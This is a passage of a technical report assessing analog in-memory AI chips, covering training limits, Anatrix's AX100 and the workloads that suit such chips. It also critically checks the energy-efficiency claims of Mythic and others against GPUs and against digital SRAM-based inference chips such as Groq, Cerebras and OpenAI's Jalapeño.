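Suppose a cell's conductance can range from 0 to 100 units. An upward pulse adds 1% of the remaining room, and a downward pulse removes 1% of the current value. At 80 units, an upward pulse adds 0.2 and a downward pulse removes 0.8. If training applies equal numbers of both, the weight should stay at 80, but each pair of pulses lowers it by about 0.6. The weight drifts towards 50, where the two pulses cancel out.

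*Towards Exact Gradient-based Training on Analog In-memory Computing* (Wu, Gokmen and colleagues, 2024) showed that this asymmetry stops the standard training method, stochastic gradient descent, from reaching an exact solution. It also proved a lower bound on the remaining error, so longer training cannot remove it. An alternative, Tiki-Taka, collects the corrections in a separate array before passing them to the weights. Wu and colleagues proved that this method can eliminate the error, and their simulations supported the proof.

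Other training methods of this kind either leave much of the work to digital circuits or need reference cells whose conductances represent zero almost exactly. *Fast and robust analog in-memory deep neural network training* (Rasch, Carta and colleagues, 2024) presents two algorithms that keep the speed of in-memory training without needing a precise zero point. The algorithms' results still depend on the cells' noise, symmetry, retention and endurance, which rules out some materials. IBM Research's *New algorithms open possibilities for training AI models on analog chips* describes noise and unreliable switching as continuing problems with both resistive and phase-change cells.

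Researchers have worked on analog training for years. HPCwire's *IBM Demonstrates Deep Neural Network Training with Analog Memory Devices* (2018) reported that IBM had matched a GPU's accuracy in training neural networks while storing and adjusting the weights in analog memory. Most recent analog work, however, has focused on inference with digitally trained models, according to *On-Chip Training and Inference using Analog CMO/HfOx ReRAM Artificial Synapses*.

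*Material to system-level benchmarking of CMOS-integrated RRAM with ultra-fast switching* cites predictions that analog training could be 100 to 1,000 times as efficient as training on GPUs. Gains that large look unlikely for large language models, because GPUs train these models in batches of up to millions of tokens. The GPUs already use each weight many times after fetching it from memory, so avoiding the fetch saves little.

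Reinforcement learning requires both inference and training. The model generates many answers, which is inference, and then trains on the grades they receive. Because its weights change every few steps, a flash chip that generated the answers would need constant reprogramming.

### The AX100 and matrix equations

The Chinese company Anatrix takes a different approach to training with its AX100 chip, which solves matrix equations instead of multiplying by stored weights. In the first example in this report, the weights (2, 1) and (0, 3) turned the inputs 4 and 5 into 13 and 15. Solving the matrix equation means finding the inputs, 4 and 5, from the weights and the outputs, 13 and 15.

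A digital chip solves a matrix equation in many steps, and the number of steps grows with the cube of the matrix's size. Anatrix's AX100 represents the equation as a circuit and reads the answer when the circuit settles. In *矩阵方程求解速度快千倍 国产新型模拟计算芯片问世*, a report in China's Science and Technology Daily, Zhang (2026) says that Anatrix completed the chip's tape-out in October. In the company's tests, each solution took less than 100 nanoseconds at about 80 milliwatts, so it used at most about 8 nanojoules. Zhang does not give the size of the matrix or the precision of the answers.

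Matrix equations come up in second-order training methods, which use the curvature of the error function to choose better corrections. Anatrix tested such a method on an autoencoder (a network that learns to compress and reconstruct data) with 2.93 million weights and on a transformer with 2.72 million. The resources needed to update the weights fell by 92% for the autoencoder and 56% for the transformer. Global Times' *Chinese firm unveils world's first fully integrated analog chip* (2026) attributes these reductions to "the method tested with the chip", so they may come partly from the algorithm rather than the hardware.

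These results have little bearing on the computation needed to train a large model, because updating the weights is only a small part of it. The forward and backward passes take about six operations per weight for every token, or 6 million per weight for a batch of a million tokens. Adam, a common update method, takes only a few dozen operations per weight for the whole batch. A second-order method would save much computation only if it reduced the number of batches, and GPUs would still do the forward and backward passes.

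The AX100 may be more useful outside AI training. For a wireless signal-processing task with 128 by 128 matrices, Anatrix estimates 20 to 207 times the throughput of existing digital chips and GPUs, and 28 to 61 times the energy efficiency. The company also reports that algorithms for planning and controlling a robot's movements ran 150 to 500% faster.

### Which workloads fit best

Small networks that process one input at a time are the best match for arrays with permanent weights. A sensor that detects a particular sound can run the same model for years, and flash keeps the weights when the power is off. Vision models are also a good match. Some use attention, but they divide each image into a fixed number of patches and process each image separately, so no cache grows over time.

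The table rates six workloads on these grounds.

| Workload | For analog arrays | Against them | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Small, stable models, one input at a time | Temperature changes | Good |
| Vision | Many models fit on one or a few chips, with no growing cache | Some loss of accuracy | Good |
| Small language models, one user | GPUs use each weight only once per fetch | 3.8 billion weights would fill 48 of Mythic's M1076 chips | Fair, if density improves |
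| Cloud decode | Most weights are fixed, and sparse models reduce the benefit of batching | Very large models, long caches and frequent model changes | Poor at present |
| Prefill | Streaming designs can keep their arrays busy | GPUs already reuse each weight many times | Fair for streaming, poor for permanent weights |
| Training | Arrays can do the forward and backward passes | Constant, precise updates and large batches | Very poor |

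## What the efficiency claims measure

Companies quote the efficiency of AI chips at several levels, from a single array to a whole server. The figure usually falls at each step up, because each step adds parts that use energy without doing any multiplication.

### From the array to the token

The table shows the usual levels.

| Level | What the figure covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
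| Array | Memory cells, converters and drivers | Traffic between arrays, digital processing, outside memory |
| Chip | Everything on the die | Outside memory, voltage regulators |
| Card | Chips, memory and regulators | The host computer |
| Whole system | Processors, fans and power supplies too | Cooling for the building |
| Tokens per joule | The output from each joule, at any of these levels | How good the output is |

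Figures for the first four levels are usually in TOPS/W. Unlike TOPS/W, tokens per joule also includes the energy a chip uses while it waits for data. Some companies write this measure as tokens per second per watt, which is the same unit.

EnCharge's efficiency figures are much lower for whole cards than for the arrays. The company's chief executive cites 150 TOPS/W for matrix multiplication in published chips. Peddie calculates about 24 TOPS/W for the EN100 card, which EnCharge rates at 200 TOPS and 8.25 watts, and about 25 TOPS/W for the four-chip card. At the EN100 card's rating, one operation takes 41.3 femtojoules. If its arrays are as efficient as the published ones, multiplication uses 6.7 of those femtojoules, and memory, data movement and control use the other 34.6. Eliminating the arrays' energy use entirely would then raise the card's efficiency to only 29 TOPS/W.

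Mythic's efficiency also falls, though less, from the chip to the card. At the M1076's launch, Mythic (2021) reported 25 TOPS at 3 watts for the chip, or 8.3 TOPS/W, and 400 TOPS at 75 watts for a card with 16 chips, or 5.3 TOPS/W. Sixteen chips at 3 watts each would use 48 watts, so the rest of the card seems to use about a third of the power.

### Mythic's four claims

In a funding announcement, Mythic (2025) claimed that a multiply-accumulate takes 17 femtojoules, that its architecture reaches 120 TOPS/W, that it is 100 times as efficient as the best GPUs, and that it can produce up to 750 times more tokens per second per watt on trillion-parameter models.

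The first two claims are the same number. At 120 trillion operations per joule, each operation takes 8.3 femtojoules, and a multiply-accumulate counts as two operations:

2 × 8.3 fJ = 16.7 fJ

Mythic compares the same efficiency figure with GPUs in two different ways. It describes 120 TOPS/W as 100 times better than a GPU, "including memory transfers", and the equivalent 17 femtojoules per multiply-accumulate as 1,000 times better. The first comparison implies that a GPU uses 1.7 picojoules per multiply-accumulate, and the second implies 17. Either could be true of some GPU at some moment. The H100 uses about 2 picojoules when its arithmetic units are busy and far more when they are waiting for data. But it is odd that the comparison including memory transfers gives the smaller advantage.

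It is also unclear which level the 120 TOPS/W refers to. Mythic attributes it to its "current APU architecture" (analog processing unit), and its homepage shows the figure next to a claim of 100 times a GPU's performance per watt "at system level". The chip that customers can buy, which Mythic now calls the M1, is much less efficient. Mythic rates it at 25 TOPS and 3 to 4 watts, or about 6 to 8 TOPS/W.

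Mythic attributes the 750-fold claim and some of its cost-per-token figures to "internal benchmarks", and names no test for the other three claims. The 750-fold figure almost certainly comes from a simulation or a projection, since a trillion weights would fill 12,500 of the company's existing chips and its next chip isn't due until 2027.

Mythic's claims have also grown over time. In 2021 it said that the M1076 used up to 10 times less power than a typical GPU or system-on-chip. The M1 has the same speed and also holds 80 million weights, but Mythic now says that it uses a hundredth of the power of a GPU. Even if that is true, the M1 may not be 100 times as efficient, because a 300-watt GPU draws 100 times as much power as a 3-watt chip but also does much more work. For data centres, Mythic's *Enterprise LLM Inference* gives a figure of 1,300 times the energy efficiency of Nvidia's Blackwell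 GPUs, without naming a model, a batch size or a precision.

### Efficiency on measured chips

Narayanan and colleagues compare the IBM and Micron chip with five earlier ones. All the efficiency figures are for 8-bit inputs, and the error is relative to the largest output.

| Chip | Memory | TOPS/W | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM and Micron | 3D NAND flash | 4.2 | 4.1% |
| Mythic, 2022 | NOR flash | 5.2 | Not given |
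| IBM HERMES, 2023 | Phase-change | 9.8 | 2.7% |
| IBM speech-recognition chip, 2023 | Phase-change | 20 | 7.4% |
| Resistive test chip, 2025 | Resistive | 20.7 | About 7% |
| Digital chip, 2026 | SRAM | 62.8 | Exact 8-bit arithmetic |

Mythic's claimed 120 TOPS/W is 23 times the 5.2 TOPS/W of its 2022 chip. The comparison lists the 5.2 as an array-level figure, but it may cover the whole chip, because delivering 16.6 TOPS at that efficiency would take 3.2 watts, about what the whole chip draws. If so, the 120 could describe the arrays alone or a newer design. Neither explanation would make the 120 figure wrong, but a buyer couldn't use it to estimate electricity costs.

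Narayanan and colleagues measured the 4.2 figure for the IBM and Micron chip while it repeated a few multiplications in a loop, so it excludes the digital processing that a finished chip would need. The figure also applies only to the chip's fast mode. Slower modes were more accurate but less efficient.

Similarly, of IBM's two phase-change chips, the one with twice the efficiency has almost three times the error. An inaccurate operation counts the same as an accurate one in TOPS/W, so comparing chips on efficiency alone favours those with larger errors.

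The most efficient chip in the table is digital. Its figure leaves out the energy for loading new weights into the SRAM, which a chip with permanent weights doesn't need. The title of the paper that introduced the chip gives 444 TOPS/W, seven times the figure in the table, presumably for numbers with fewer bits.

### Which GPU, doing what

Mythic's claims also depend on what "a GPU" means. Nvidia's current system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, has 72 Rubin GPUs in a rack, and Nvidia says that a 100-megawatt data centre can run 40,000 of them. That is 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, including its share of the processors and networking. Dividing Nvidia's peak speeds by 2.5 kilowatts gives the efficiencies below.

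| Number format | Peak speed per GPU, trillion operations per second | TOPS/W | Mythic's 120 TOPS/W relative to this |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 4,000 | 1.6 | 75 times |
| 8-bit | 17,500 | 7 | 17 times |
| 4-bit | 35,000 | 14 | 9 times |
| 4-bit, skipping zeros | 50,000 | 20 | 6 times |

Mythic's claim of a 100-fold advantage is therefore close to right if the GPU works with 16-bit numbers. But one of Mythic's investors describes the chip's operation as an 8-bit multiply and add, and the advantage over a GPU working with 8-bit numbers is 17-fold. The M1, at 6 to 8 TOPS/W, has no advantage over Rubin on this measure. Matching Rubin with a 40-nanometre process is impressive, since Nvidia uses a far newer one.

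Peak speeds overstate the GPU's efficiency, however, especially when it generates text for only a few users. Measured energy per token is a better baseline. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Luv Verma, 2026) measured it on a single H100. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 models on H100 and B200 GPUs, and *Where Does the Energy Go?* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured a whole server with two of Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 cards.

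| Hardware | Model and task | Batch | Joules per token | Tokens per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Qwen3-32B, maths | 1 | 12.85 | 0.08 |
| H100 | Qwen3-32B, maths | 64 | 0.30 | 3.3 |
| B200 | Qwen3-32B, chat | 512 | 0.151 | 6.6 |
| B200 | Qwen3-32B, long reasoning | 128 | 0.312 | 3.2 |
| Four B200s | Qwen3-235B, long reasoning | Large | About 0.4 | 2.5 |
| Server with two RTX PRO 6000s | Qwen3.8-27B, maths | 1 | 29.8 | 0.03 |
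| Server with two RTX PRO 6000s | Qwen3.8-27B, chat | About 20 | 0.92 | 1.1 |

The first five rows count only the GPUs' energy. The same model runs 85 times as efficiently in the third row as in the first, mostly because the GPU serves more users at once. A company that compared its chip with a GPU serving one user could claim almost 100 times the efficiency even if the chip were no more efficient than a GPU serving many users.

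Comparisons between GPU generations vary just as widely. According to AMD's *The Many Aspects of Inference Performance* (2026), Nvidia presented its GB300 system as delivering 50 times as many tokens per watt as the previous generation, Hopper. The GB300 used 4-bit numbers and a method that predicts several tokens at a time, while Hopper used 8-bit numbers. AMD competes with Nvidia and has reason to criticize the comparison, but Chung and colleagues also found a much smaller gap between the B200 and the H100, which belong to the same two generations. With the same limit on delay, the median energy saving for language models was 35%, or about 1.5 times the efficiency.

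The GPUs used for comparison are also improving. Nvidia expects Rubin to produce up to 10 times as many tokens per megawatt as its predecessor, Blackwell, on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion weights. With the full tenfold gain, a claim of 750 times Blackwell's efficiency would become 75 times Rubin's before Mythic's next chip goes on sale. Karfakis and Gupta cite system studies that project 40 to 140 times the efficiency of Nvidia's A100, a GPU from 2020, for models that fit on the analog chips.

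The measurements allow a rough check of the 750-fold claim. Qwen3-235B, the largest model in the table, uses 22 billion of its 235 billion weights for each token. Dividing its 0.4 joules per token by 750 gives 0.53 millijoules. Multiplying by 22 billion weights takes 44 billion operations, which use 0.37 millijoules at 120 TOPS/W. That leaves about 0.17 millijoules for attention, communication between chips and everything else. This would be enough to read 3 megabytes from HBM at the 55 picojoules per byte measured on the H200, but the KV cache of Llama 3 70B takes up 1.3 gigabytes for a text of 4,000 tokens.

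Other models have smaller caches, and a model with a trillion weights might use more energy on GPUs. Either would allow a larger gain. Mythic could also compare its chips with GPUs that serve only a few users. But a 750-fold gain over a busy GPU looks unachievable unless reading the cache also takes hundreds of times less energy.

### How batching changes the comparison

When a GPU generates one token for each of B users in a batch, it fetches the weights once but does the multiplications B times. The batch uses

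E_fetch + B × E_compute

and produces B tokens, so the energy per token is

E(B) = E_fetch / B + E_compute

Verma's measurements of Qwen3-32B fit this formula well. The measurements at batch sizes of 1 and 64 give an E_fetch of 12.75 joules and an E_compute of 0.10 joules. With those values, the formula predicts 0.90 joules for a batch of 16, and Verma measured 0.88.

The two constants also make physical sense. A model with 32 billion weights needs 64 billion operations per token. At 1 picojoule each, these take 0.064 joules, which is most of E_compute. Reading the 64 gigabytes of 16-bit weights at 55 picojoules per byte takes about 3.5 joules, or about a quarter of E_fetch. The rest is mostly energy the GPU uses while it waits for the weights. When Verma stored the same model with 4-bit weights, E_fetch fell to 8.1 joules and E_compute stayed at 0.10.

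The next table uses the formula to show how much energy a chip would save if it never fetched weights but used as much energy for arithmetic as the GPU does.

| Batch | E_fetch / B | E_compute | Joules per token | Saving from never fetching weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.75 | 0.10 | 12.85 | About 130 times |
| 16 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 9 times |
| 64 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 3 times |
| 256 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 1.5 times |

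Leaving the weights in place improves energy efficiency by a factor of more than 100 for one user, but by a factor of only 1.5 for 256 users. Any further advantage at 256 users has to come from arithmetic that uses less energy, and arithmetic is the part of the work in which a GPU gets closest to its peak TOPS/W.

A batch of 256 is an extrapolation here, because the weights take up 64 of the H100's 80 gigabytes and the remaining memory could not hold that many users' caches. But large services do run batches of about this size on newer GPUs. Nvidia reports that a B200 can generate more than 10,000 tokens per second with Llama 3.3 70B while each user receives 50 per second, or about 200 users per GPU.

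Arithmetic that used less energy would widen the gap at every batch size. At the 5.2 TOPS/W of Mythic's 2022 chip, the 64 billion operations take 12 millijoules. The H100 uses about 1,000 times as much energy per token when serving one user and 12 times as much when serving 256. At 120 TOPS/W, those ratios would be 24,000 and 280. A figure such as "750 times" is therefore very little use for judging a chip unless the batch size is also given.

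These ratios count only the analog chip's multiplications, and the single-user ratios leave out any power drawn by idle chips. Qwen3-32B would fill 400 of Mythic's M1 chips. Each of its 64 layers has about four weight multiplications that must run in sequence, so each token takes about 256 steps. At 9.6 microseconds per step, the system could produce at most about 400 tokens per second for one user, and almost all the chips would be idle at any moment. If each chip drew 1 watt, the low end of Mythic's range for light workloads, the system would use 1 joule per token, and its advantage over the H100 would fall from 1,000 times to 13 times.

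Analog chips therefore need many users too, unless they can switch off almost completely between steps. Flash memory makes that possible in principle because it keeps the weights without power, but the converters and digital circuits would have to turn back on within microseconds.

Batching works less well for mixture-of-experts models, which helps analog chips. In Verma's tests, Qwen3-30B-A3B took 0.66 joules per token at a batch of 16, about a quarter more than the formula predicts from the batches of 1 and 64. Services that must answer very quickly also can't use the batch sizes at which GPUs are most efficient.

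The KV cache also makes GPUs less efficient, but most analog designs wouldn't avoid this problem. Chung and colleagues measured Qwen3-32B using 0.209 joules per token for chat and 0.312 for long reasoning, both at a batch size of 128. The reasoning answers were 11 times as long, so the GPU had to read much larger caches. An analog chip that keeps its cache in ordinary memory has to read it too.

### The limit set by everything else

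Attention, the cache and the other digital steps set a ceiling on the improvement. If multiplication by weights takes a share f of the energy and becomes s times cheaper, the whole system improves by

1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

If f is 95% and s is 100, overall energy efficiency improves by a factor of 1 / (0.05 + 0.0095), or about 17. The 5% of the work that doesn't become more efficient then uses 84% of the energy.

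| Share of energy spent on multiplication by weights | 10 times cheaper | 100 times cheaper | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 times | 9 times | 10 times |
| 95% | 7 times | 17 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 9 times | 50 times | 100 times |

Mythic says that matrix multiplication makes up 95% of AI workloads, meaning 95% of the arithmetic. Its share of the energy is higher when a GPU serves one user with a short text, because fetching weights then uses most of the energy, and lower with long texts, where attention takes up more of the work. To make a whole system 100 times as efficient, Mythic would need arrays 1,000 times as efficient and a workload in which multiplication by weights takes more than 99% of the energy.

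Designers can also make the digital part more efficient. The digital die in Mythic's Vanguard uses a 5-nanometre process, much newer than the analog die's. That should help, but a digital competitor can use the same process for its own attention circuits. Karfakis and Gupta warn that digital operations can become the main limit on an analog accelerator's energy and area.

The maximum gain is even smaller for a whole server. In the tests by Luo and colleagues, the GPUs used 55 to 59% of the energy, and the processors, memory, fans and power supplies used the rest. If an analog chip replaced the GPUs, used a hundredth of their energy and changed nothing else, the server would become only 2.2 to 2.4 times as efficient.

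That case is pessimistic because the server had two 330-watt processors for only two GPUs, and a buyer of low-power chips would probably choose smaller processors and fans. Faster chips would also spread the server's fixed power over more tokens. Even so, some of the energy has little to do with the AI chip. A coding agent in the same study used 58 joules per token, 63 times as much as a busy chat service, partly because the processors kept running commands and tests while the GPUs waited.

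### What a credible claim has to state

*Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026), which measured H100 and H200 GPUs, recommends that operators report energy together with latency, throughput, batch size, and the lengths of the prompt and the answer. A comparison between an analog chip and a GPU needs a little more:

- The precision of the weights, inputs and outputs on both chips. The GPU should run a 4-bit model if the analog chip is no more accurate than that.
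- The accuracy of the finished model on both chips, including on long answers, where analog errors can build up.
- The model, with its total weights, the weights it uses per token and the length of the text.
- The batch size on both chips, with the GPU at the batch size its operator would actually choose.
- The latency, meaning the wait for the first token and the time between tokens.
- The power boundary: whether the figure covers the array, chip, card or whole system, whether it includes idle chips, and whether someone measured it or simulated it.

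## Digital chips built for the same bottleneck

Several companies have built digital chips that, like analog chips, move less data by not fetching every weight from HBM, and some are already on sale. Each of these chips removes part of the advantage an analog chip would have over a GPU.

### Arithmetic inside SRAM

A digital in-memory chip puts a tiny multiplier next to each SRAM cell and needs no DACs or ADCs. *FusionCIM* (2026), which proposes an accelerator for language models, describes the usual layout. The inputs travel along the rows, each multiplier combines its input with the stored weight, and a tree of adders sums the products for each output. If the chip takes the inputs one bit at a time, each multiplier can be a single logic gate.

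The Californian start-up d-Matrix sells a card of this type called Corsair. It has two chips with 1 gigabyte of SRAM each, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), so it can hold 2 billion 8-bit weights. TechPowerUp lists a memory bandwidth of 150 terabytes per second, more than 30 times what the H200 delivered in the earlier measurements, and a peak of 2,400 trillion 8-bit operations per second. The card can have up to 256 gigabytes of slower memory for larger models, but then it has to fetch weights from that memory.

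d-Matrix (2026) announced in June that Corsair was in full production on a 6-nanometre process. Customers are expected to pair it with GPUs, which read the prompt while Corsair generates the answer. The company cites a test by Gimlet Labs in which adding Corsair cards to GPUs cut a response time from 24 seconds to less than two.

### Whole models in on-chip memory

The arithmetic can also be done next to the memory array instead of inside it. IBM's NorthPole has 256 small cores, each with its own memory and arithmetic units. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy et al., 2025) describes a system that spreads a model with 8 billion 4-bit weights over 84 NorthPole cards. All the weights and the KV cache stay on the chips, and only the short lists of numbers passed between layers travel from card to card.

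The system served 28 users at once and gave each a token every 2.8 milliseconds, or about 360 per second. But it wasn't especially efficient. Its six servers drew 10 kilowatts and produced about 9,550 tokens per second, or roughly 1 joule per token. A busy GPU server measured by Luo and colleagues used 0.92 joules per token for a model more than three times as large. Part of the reason is that NorthPole's servers draw 3.7 kilowatts even when idle. IBM also made the chip on a 12-nanometre process, and it is still a research prototype.

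Groq developed a similar idea commercially, and Nvidia took over its technology and much of its team in a deal that Peake puts at $20 billion. Each Groq 3 chip has only 500 megabytes of SRAM, but CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU* reports that the chip reads this memory at 150 terabytes per second, compared with 22 for the HBM on a Rubin GPU. At those speeds, the Groq chip can read all of its SRAM in 3.3 microseconds, while the Rubin GPU takes 13 milliseconds to read its 288 gigabytes of HBM.

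A large model has to be spread over hundreds of these chips, and waiting for each other could easily cancel out the time they save. Groq's compiler avoids these delays by planning every calculation and transfer in advance, down to the clock cycle. Nvidia reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measured 3,431 tokens per second on a model with 31 billion weights and a prompt of 100,000 tokens.

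Each fetch from SRAM also uses much less energy. Hadidi (2026) estimates in *Should You Split Decode?* that a tray of eight Groq 3 chips draws 3,000 watts. At its full bandwidth of 1,200 terabytes per second, the tray would use 2.5 picojoules per byte read, including the energy for arithmetic, while the H200's HBM alone used 55.

Digital chips built for the same bottleneck greatly reduce the energy an analog chip can save. At 5.2 TOPS/W, Mythic's 2022 analog chip uses about 0.38 picojoules per multiply-accumulate. A GPU that fetches an 8-bit weight and uses it once needs about 57 picojoules, or 150 times as much, but the Groq tray needs only about 6.5 times as much as Mythic's chip. The comparison is rough because the tray's power is an estimate and real workloads don't reach full bandwidth. However, the tray's figure includes its host processor, while Mythic's includes nothing outside the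 chip.

Cerebras goes further and makes one chip out of most of a silicon wafer. Futurum Group's *Cerebras CS-4 Makes the Rack the New Chip* (2026) lists 44 gigabytes of SRAM and 43,200 terabytes per second of bandwidth for each wafer, with three wafers in a rack. Xie, Shan and Chu explain in *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* (2026) that Cerebras kept its existing 5-nanometre chip design and doubled the speed by raising the power and clock frequency.

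The table compares these chips with Mythic's current chip and with two that use HBM. The times are calculated as if each chip reads its whole memory at full bandwidth.

| Chip | 8-bit weights it can hold | Time to use them all once | Power | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM NorthPole | 192 million | 15 µs | Under 55 W per card | Research prototype |
| d-Matrix Corsair card | 2 billion | 13 µs | – | In production |
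| Nvidia Groq 3 | 500 million | 3.3 µs | About 375 W (estimate) | In production |
| Cerebras WSE-3 Turbo | 44 billion | 1 µs | – | Shipping |
| Mythic M1076 | 80 million | 9.6 µs | 3 to 4 W | On sale |
| OpenAI Jalapeño | 232 billion | 15 ms | 700 W | First deployment due by end of 2026 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 288 billion | 13 ms | 1,800 to 2,300 W | Shipping |

Mythic's chip goes through its weights faster than NorthPole or Corsair, but more slowly than Groq 3 or the Cerebras chip. Its main advantage is low power, but it holds the fewest weights.

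### A custom chip that keeps HBM

OpenAI designed the Jalapeño chip with Broadcom for its own inference. The chip still fetches weights from HBM but wastes less time doing so. According to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), each group of cores has its own nearby slice of HBM, and a separate fast network handles the most common exchanges between cores. Based on OpenAI's patents, TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* reports that the arithmetic units hold a block of weights in place while the inputs stream past, as in Google's TPU chips.

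Jalapeño peaks at 13,400 trillion 4-bit operations per second, or 19 TOPS/W, about the same efficiency as Rubin at 1,800 watts. Any advantage over Rubin therefore has to come from keeping the chip busy, which TOPS/W doesn't measure.

OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that the chip produced 1.5 to 1.9 times as many tokens per watt at peak throughput as Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 on three open models. With DeepSeek R1, the advantage was 1.7 times at peak throughput, but Jalapeño produced 104 times as many tokens per kilowatt as the GB300 at 169 tokens per second for each user, the GB300's maximum speed. A chipmaker can therefore claim that even a digital chip with ordinary HBM is 100 times as efficient as a GPU by choosing the right operating point.

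OpenAI based these comparisons on the rated power of the chips alone. Shan, Xie and Nanos watched the tests in OpenAI's laboratory but relied on the company's figures for *OpenAI Jalapeño* (2026). They consider Blackwell, the generation of the GB200 and GB300, the wrong comparison because Rubin is already shipping. Against early Rubin results, Jalapeño still produced more tokens per megawatt and about the same number per dollar. Most of Jalapeño's production is due in late 2027.

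### Fewer bits and fewer fetches on GPUs

GPUs now also move less data per token. Nvidia introduced support for 8-bit floating-point numbers with Hopper in 2022 and 4-bit ones with Blackwell in 2024, according to Peake's history of its chips. Fetching a 4-bit weight takes a quarter as much energy as fetching a 16-bit one, and four times as many fit in the GPU's memory.

Analog chips gain less from using fewer bits per weight. A flash cell that stores one weight takes up the same space whether the weight has 4 bits or 8, although fewer bits do allow simpler converters.

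Shorter numbers can make a model less accurate, so models may need retraining for digital chips too. DeBole and colleagues trained their 8-billion-weight model for two weeks on eight H100s to prepare it for NorthPole. It then averaged 56.8 on 19 benchmarks, against 56.4 for the 16-bit original. The analog models in earlier sections rarely regained as much of their original accuracy.

Another method, speculative decoding, reduces the number of fetches. A small model predicts the next several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. In a version ServeTheHome describes, seven predictions and one such pass yield up to eight tokens. The GPU then fetches the large model's weights once instead of up to eight times, which gives a single user some of the benefit of batching. Shan and colleagues estimate that this makes each token three to five times cheaper. An analog array has no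 weight fetches to eliminate, and it would still have to do the multiplications for every prediction, including the wrong ones.

### When analog uses less energy than digital

A digital array needs about one addition per product, so its energy per multiplication is about the same at any size. An analog array uses less energy per multiplication as it grows, because more rows share each analog-to-digital conversion. It therefore has to be large to compete with a digital array.

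Sun and colleagues calculated that, for SRAM arrays on a 28-nanometre process with 8-bit numbers, digital arrays use less energy up to a size of 64 by 64 and analog arrays use less above that. Enlarging the analog array from 32 by 32 to 1,024 by 1,024 made it about ten times as efficient. Digital arrays did more operations per second for their area at every size, because adders are faster than ADCs.

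Those results assume a full array that never reloads its weights. Sun and colleagues simulated four small networks for sensors and similar devices, and included the energy of loading weights from outside memory. The two kinds of chip were about equally efficient on average. Large analog arrays were often partly empty, and some layers used each weight only once before the chip replaced it, a problem a flash chip wouldn't have.

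Whether analog or digital circuits use less energy also depends on precision. *A Review of SRAM-based Compute-in-Memory Circuits* (2024) finds that digital circuits use less at 1 to 2 bits, where the logic is very simple, and at 10 bits or more, where thermal noise raises the energy analog circuits need. It puts the best range for analog at 3 to 8 bits. Murmann estimated that analog's advantage disappears above 6 or 7 bits. Most language models now run at 4 to 8 bits, so precision alone doesn't rule analog out.

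*Benchmarking and modeling of analog and digital SRAM in-memory computing architectures* (2023) found an analog array that reached about 1,800 TOPS/W because its converters were efficient and their energy use was spread across a large array. But this is a peak figure for the array alone. Another array, which Sun and colleagues used to check their model, reached 1,540 TOPS/W with weights of only 2 bits. In a comparison by Narayanan and colleagues, the digital chip was three times as efficient as the best analog chip at 8-bit inputs.

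Digital chips gain more from newer manufacturing processes than analog ones do. The 2023 benchmarking study found that the process node made little difference to the energy efficiency of analog designs, while digital ones became denser and used less power. A smaller logic gate has less capacitance to charge and can run at a lower voltage. But a precise ADC needs a certain capacitance to limit thermal noise, whatever the process, and a lower voltage gives it a weaker signal to measure. Sun and colleagues found their crossover at 28 nanometres. At 3 nanometres, the process used for Jalapeño, an analog array would probably have to be larger or less precise to beat a digital design.

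### The case for flash

Supporters of analog chips reply that SRAM takes up too much space and has to be reloaded. The IBM and Micron chip holds about 35 times as many weights per square millimetre as the digital SRAM chip Narayanan and colleagues compare it with.

The reloading argument applies to chips that hold only part of a model at a time. NorthPole and Groq 3 can avoid reloading by spreading the model over enough chips. They still have to load the weights each time they power on, so flash is clearly better for a sensor that is switched off most of the time.

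The density argument is weaker than it looks, because the SRAM chip in the comparison is a small test chip on a 16-nanometre process. A trillion 8-bit weights would fill 100 wafers at that chip's density. They would fill about 23 Cerebras wafers, which hold 44 gigabytes each, and 34 wafers of Mythic's 2022 flash chip, or about 17 after a perfect shrink to 28 nanometres. So SRAM on a modern process already holds roughly as many weights per wafer as Mythic's type of flash, and the Cerebras wafer also includes all its processors.

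3D NAND still has an advantage. Its cells store 4-bit weights, and at 4 bits Cerebras would need 12 wafers. The IBM and Micron design would need about six, three of flash and three of logic, and its logic wafers use a cheaper, older process. But that design is a test chip without the digital circuits of a finished product.

### Competing for the same job

Nvidia already sells a system that gives fixed-weight multiplication to a separate chip. In one arrangement Nvidia describes, Rubin GPUs process the prompt, store the KV cache and compute attention, while Groq 3 chips run the feed-forward layers, which hold most of a model's weights. An analog accelerator in a data centre would do much the same job as the Groq chips. Narayanan and colleagues see this trend as an opening for analog chips, and the software for dividing the work now exists. But analog chips would have to replace Groq's, which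 Nvidia put into full production in August 2026.

Dividing the work also adds overhead, because DeepSeek-V3 would have to send data between the two groups of chips 116 times for each token. Hadidi, who has worked at d-Matrix, modelled such systems with several types of digital chip and found no reliable gain in the number of requests served per kilowatt. Most of the estimates favoured keeping attention and the feed-forward layers together. An analog accelerator would face the same communication overhead, so efficient multiplication alone might not make the system more efficient.

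Analog chips will also face better competitors by the time they arrive. Mythic's Vanguard is due in 2027, when OpenAI plans to be making Jalapeño in volume, and OpenAI is already well into developing Jalapeño's successor. By then, comparing analog chips with Blackwell will be of little use for judging a buyer's alternatives.

Some inference is moving off GPUs regardless of analog chips. Cerebras (2026) has an agreement to supply OpenAI with 750 megawatts of its systems, and OpenAI (2026) plans to deploy gigawatts of Jalapeño chips. OpenAI will keep buying Nvidia's chips for both training and inference, and Jalapeño isn't designed for training. But if analog chips succeed in data centres, some of the chips they replace may be digital inference chips that had already taken the work from GPUs.

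## What Mythic and other analog companies have sold

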